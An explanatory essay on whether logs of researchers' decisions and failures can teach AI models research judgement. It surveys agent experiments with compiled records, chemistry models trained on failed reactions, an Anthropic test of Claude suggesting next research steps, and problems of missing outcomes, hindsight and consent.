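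Records of agents are a poor substitute for records of people, partly because agents tend to have the same ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 AI models to propose hypotheses based on published papers. In materials science, they estimated that ten proposals from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 different ideas, while ten proposals from ten different models contained only 3.6.

### What AI agents do with the records

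Liu and colleagues also tested whether detailed records help AI agents, but they compiled these records from papers, released code, experts' lists of what a reproduction requires, and logs of earlier AI agents, rather than recording people at work. One agent received the compiled record, and the other received the paper and any released code. For the seven projects without a published paper, a language model wrote one. Both agents then answered the same 450 questions.

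| Subject of the question | Number | Correct with paper and code | Correct with compiled record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and methods | 300 | 80.8% | 95.6% |
| Settings needed to repeat the work | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Failed attempts | 35 | 15.7% | 81.4% |
| All | 450 | 72.4% | 93.7% |

The difference on failed attempts was almost inevitable, since only the compiled record contained the answers. The questions about results and methods in the 23 real papers give a fairer comparison, because both agents had the information they needed. Accuracy on these was 89.8% with the paper and 96.7% with the record, which suggests that a well-organised record is somewhat easier to use than a paper.

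In the next experiment, agents tried to reproduce parts of 15 papers. They averaged 57.4% when given the paper and code and 64.4% when given the record, and the difference was largest on the hardest tasks. But the experts' lists had gone into the records, and the judge marked the agents against requirements of the same kind, so agents with the record may have had something close to the marking scheme.

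The last experiment is the most relevant to research because the agents had to improve on an existing solution. They worked on five open-ended machine-learning problems, with up to eight hours and $50 for each attempt. The record contained the failures of earlier agents, but Liu and colleagues removed any attempt that had beaten the existing solution so that the agents couldn't copy it.

The agent with the record made useful progress earlier on all five problems. On one, it decided after 9 minutes to write a library of code by hand, while the other agent tried different prompts for about six hours before it noticed the same idea. On another, the agent without the record tried a method after 19 minutes and gave it up, then tried it again more than five hours later because it had forgotten the first failure.

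But the agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five problems. One of the two it lost was about making a calculation run faster. It stuck to a design that the record recommended, while the other agent kept redesigning its program. After 48 minutes, the other agent thought of compressing the input to eight-bit numbers, which wasn't in the record, and this put it ahead. On the other problem it lost, the agent with the record worked through all the alternatives in the record, while the other agent spent the full eight hours improving one simple design.

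Liu and colleagues repeated these two comparisons with an older, weaker model, and the agent with the record won both. They think a record helps most when it contains ideas the agent could not have found by itself. This seems plausible, but five problems are too few to show it. If they are right, a log of ordinary researchers' failures could hold back a system meant to work like the best researchers.

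In all these experiments, agents read the records in their prompts, and nobody trained a model on them. The experiments show that an agent can use a record of research, but not that a model can learn a researcher's judgement from one.

### Training on chemists' failures

In a 2016 experiment on vanadium selenites, chemists trained a model on nearly 4,000 reactions, including failed ones, from a decade of work in one laboratory, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) reports that the team first had to transcribe the failed reactions. According to ChemistryViews, 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% of those chosen by experienced chemists.

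Four thousand reactions in ten years is about eight a week, so an ordinary laboratory can collect enough for a narrow problem if somebody keeps notes, but many laboratories don't. In *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) set out to capture the unwritten rules that chemists use to find the right conditions for making a new material. They had to reconstruct a typical series of failed attempts.

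A more recent experiment measured when data on failures is useful. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that had learned from about 396,000 patented examples to predict the products of chemical reactions. They tried two ways to improve it on one narrow family of reactions. The first was fine-tuning on successful reactions only. The second was reinforcement learning, with the reward supplied by another model trained to tell successes from failures.

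| Examples available | Accuracy after fine-tuning on successes | Accuracy after reinforcement learning with failures too |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes and 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes and 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

With only 22 successes, fine-tuning on them gave no improvement over the original model, so the failures helped. With 220, fine-tuning on the successes worked better. The best researchers also have few achievements compared with their failures, so the result with 22 successes is encouraging for attempts to learn from them. But a developer who can get more successes should probably do so.

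Toniato and colleagues generated the failures artificially, by moving one atom in the correct product to the wrong position. They consider such a near miss much more informative than a randomly chosen wrong answer. They also tried data from real laboratory screening, with a smaller set of successes, and the gain was smaller. On that data, the model's ten best guesses included the right answer 44.1% of the time with reinforcement learning and 42.7% without it.

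*FREA* (2026) also used artificial failures, this time to teach a model to recognise which reactions are feasible. Averaged over four sources of test data, the chance that the model would rank a feasible reaction above an infeasible one rose from 71.4% to 75.2%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the improvement is uncertain. If it is real, chemists may not need to record every failure, because a program can generate convincing ones, though it would be much harder to generate a convincing example of a great scientist choosing the wrong problem.

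Published chemistry misleads a model by overrepresenting chemists' habitual choices as well as by leaving out failures. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2022 study which found that almost 45,000 of 75,600 published reactions of one type used the same reagent. When the chemists deliberately copied this habit in their training data, the model's errors grew by about 30%. Copying the published surplus of successes reduced the correlation between predictions and real results from 0.78 to 0.49. A complete log from one laboratory would include the failures but still reflect its chemists' habits.

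### Choosing the next step in a real investigation

Anthropic has used logs to test research judgement more directly. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It then showed various Claude models only what had happened before that moment and asked them for a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

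In these 129 moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, and it is easier to improve on a choice that turned out badly. The result therefore doesn't mean that the newer model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

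The overall figure depends on how common detours are. If the judge prefers the model's suggestion at 64% of detours and 20% of other moments, and detours make up one moment in ten, the overall figure would be about 24%. Detours would have to make up more than two thirds of all moments for the judge to prefer the model's suggestion more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models faced the same moments.

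The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. The comparison probably favours the model's suggestion when the researcher's choice is known to have disappointed, and the 20% result suggests that it favours the researcher's choice when that is known to have worked.

### The experiments nobody ran

Any log of research contains outcomes only for the options that somebody chose, which Air Street Press calls the selective labels problem. If a laboratory considers five experiments a week and runs one, after 50 weeks it has 50 outcomes and 200 blanks. A laboratory may also skip an experiment for reasons unrelated to scientific judgement. In the essay's example, a laboratory never uses a certain kind of electron microscopy because it doesn't own the microscope. A model trained on its log could learn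 that the technique is rarely the right choice.

Missing outcomes are less of a problem for pure imitation than for other uses of the log. Training a model to copy a researcher's choices requires a record of which options she considered and which she picked, but not of what would have happened otherwise. Outcomes are needed to judge whose choices are worth copying, or to train the model to make better choices than the researcher did.

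Air Street Press suggests that laboratories should sometimes run the second-best experiment as well, and that funders could set aside a small part of each grant for this. If the laboratory in the example did so once every ten weeks, it would fill five of its 200 blanks in a year. At that rate, it would need many years to learn whether its first choices were usually better.

Robots can fill in missing experimental results much faster. The essay describes a mobile robot in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, using each result to choose later experiments, and found catalyst mixtures six times as active as those it started with. But people had chosen the robot's goal and the ten variables it could change. Trying every alternative goal could take years.

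### Failures without a cause

A log can also mislead a model by recording that something failed without recording why. Air Street Press cites a review of 234 medical studies with negative results, which found that only 30% discussed statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect if there is one. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the treatment doesn't work or the study was too small. Toniato and colleagues note that when a chemical reaction fails, it is often unclear whether the ingredients didn't react at all or produced something unexpected.

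Records of failed experiments can make a pair of ingredients look useless when it would react under different conditions. *Robust out-of-distribution prediction of Buchwald–Hartwig reactions* describes a test on 11 pairs that had failed to react successfully in earlier experiments. A model ranked 1,092 combinations of conditions for each pair, and chemists tried the top four. Ten of the 11 pairs reacted successfully. Six of the pairs had failed only once before, so a log that listed them as useless would have relied on a single experiment for each.

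Mathematicians have an advantage in recording failures. The mathematician Eduardo Sontag argues that an AI working in a formal language such as Lean could save every branch of its search, including both exact statements of what it tried and checked counterexamples to the ones that turned out false. A counterexample is the ideal record of failure because it proves that the idea can't work in that form. A proof attempt abandoned for lack of ideas is less informative, since somebody else might complete it.

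Researchers can also record the wrong reason for a failure. With a tool like the one Liu and colleagues built, Einstein might have logged his nearly correct equations of gravity as a dead end and blamed a conflict with Newton's law. An agent that trusted the entry would have avoided the equations he published three years later.

### Logs that people tidy

Logs lose much of their value if people write them with hindsight. Air Street Press warns that scientists often tidy electronic notebooks after the event, and that they will write for the record once they know somebody is scoring their decisions. It proposes saving information before the outcome is known, including the evidence at the time, the options, the expected result of each and the reason for the choice. Air Street Press considers ten minutes of honest reflection per decision reasonable, but someone who records five decisions a day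 would spend 50 minutes on this, so it would probably work only for the larger decisions.

Automatic recording takes less effort, but it doesn't completely avoid hindsight. Liu and colleagues' tool summarises a session after it ends, so the agent records the reasons for a decision with access to the session's outcome. The tool also shortens conversation into terse notes, which removes some of the hesitation an imitator might learn from. Keeping the original conversation with the summary would largely solve both problems.

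Minnesota's long recordings have the opposite weakness, because keystrokes and screen video are hard to tidy up afterwards but mostly show what people did. The project relies on a few interviews to learn why they did it. If the interviews are months apart, people may be reconstructing their reasons from memory, as Einstein did in his recollections, so their answers may be less reliable than notes made at the time, such as his notebook.

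### Whether the best researchers would take part

Nobody seems to have asked elite researchers whether they would agree to be recorded. They have reason to refuse, since a full recording would reveal their unpublished ideas to competitors, along with their mistakes and careless remarks about colleagues. Their students and collaborators would also be recorded, so they would have to agree too. Recording whole working days is a much bigger request than publishing failed reactions, and *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* says that even persuading chemists to do the latter will take a long change of culture.

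The existing schemes only partly deal with these worries. Liu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet have detailed controls over who can see the record of failed attempts. Reinhardt would remove faces, voices and other identifying details from the data. This protects people, but developers then can't train a model on the best researchers alone unless the data keep some anonymous measure of ability. He also wants the pilot laboratories to show that scientists stay productive under heavy monitoring, which isn't certain.

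Recording people only after they become famous would miss much of their best work. Recording them earlier would mean also recording many people who never become exceptional. If one scientist in a thousand becomes exceptional, a random sample of 10,000 beginners would contain about ten of them. At 3.3 million tokens per person a year, the group would produce 33 billion tokens annually, of which about 33 million would come from those ten. Storage would be cheap, but getting 10,000 people to agree to be recorded would be hard.

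AI safety may be one of the easier fields to record. Much of the work is done on computers, many researchers talk to AI agents all day, and some would have a strong personal reason to help. The companies that employ them may already hold the most useful records, as Anthropic's experiment suggests, but outsiders would benefit only if the companies shared them.

Evidence that the records improve a model's judgement would also help recruitment. Air Street Press proposes training one model on papers alone and another on papers and recorded decisions, then asking both to rank possible experiments in unfamiliar projects. Nobody seems to have done this yet, and it would be expensive. If the models picked the best experiment 55% and 60% of the time, detecting the difference reliably could take about 1,500 decisions, and for each decision laboratories would have to run several of the options to find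 out which was best.
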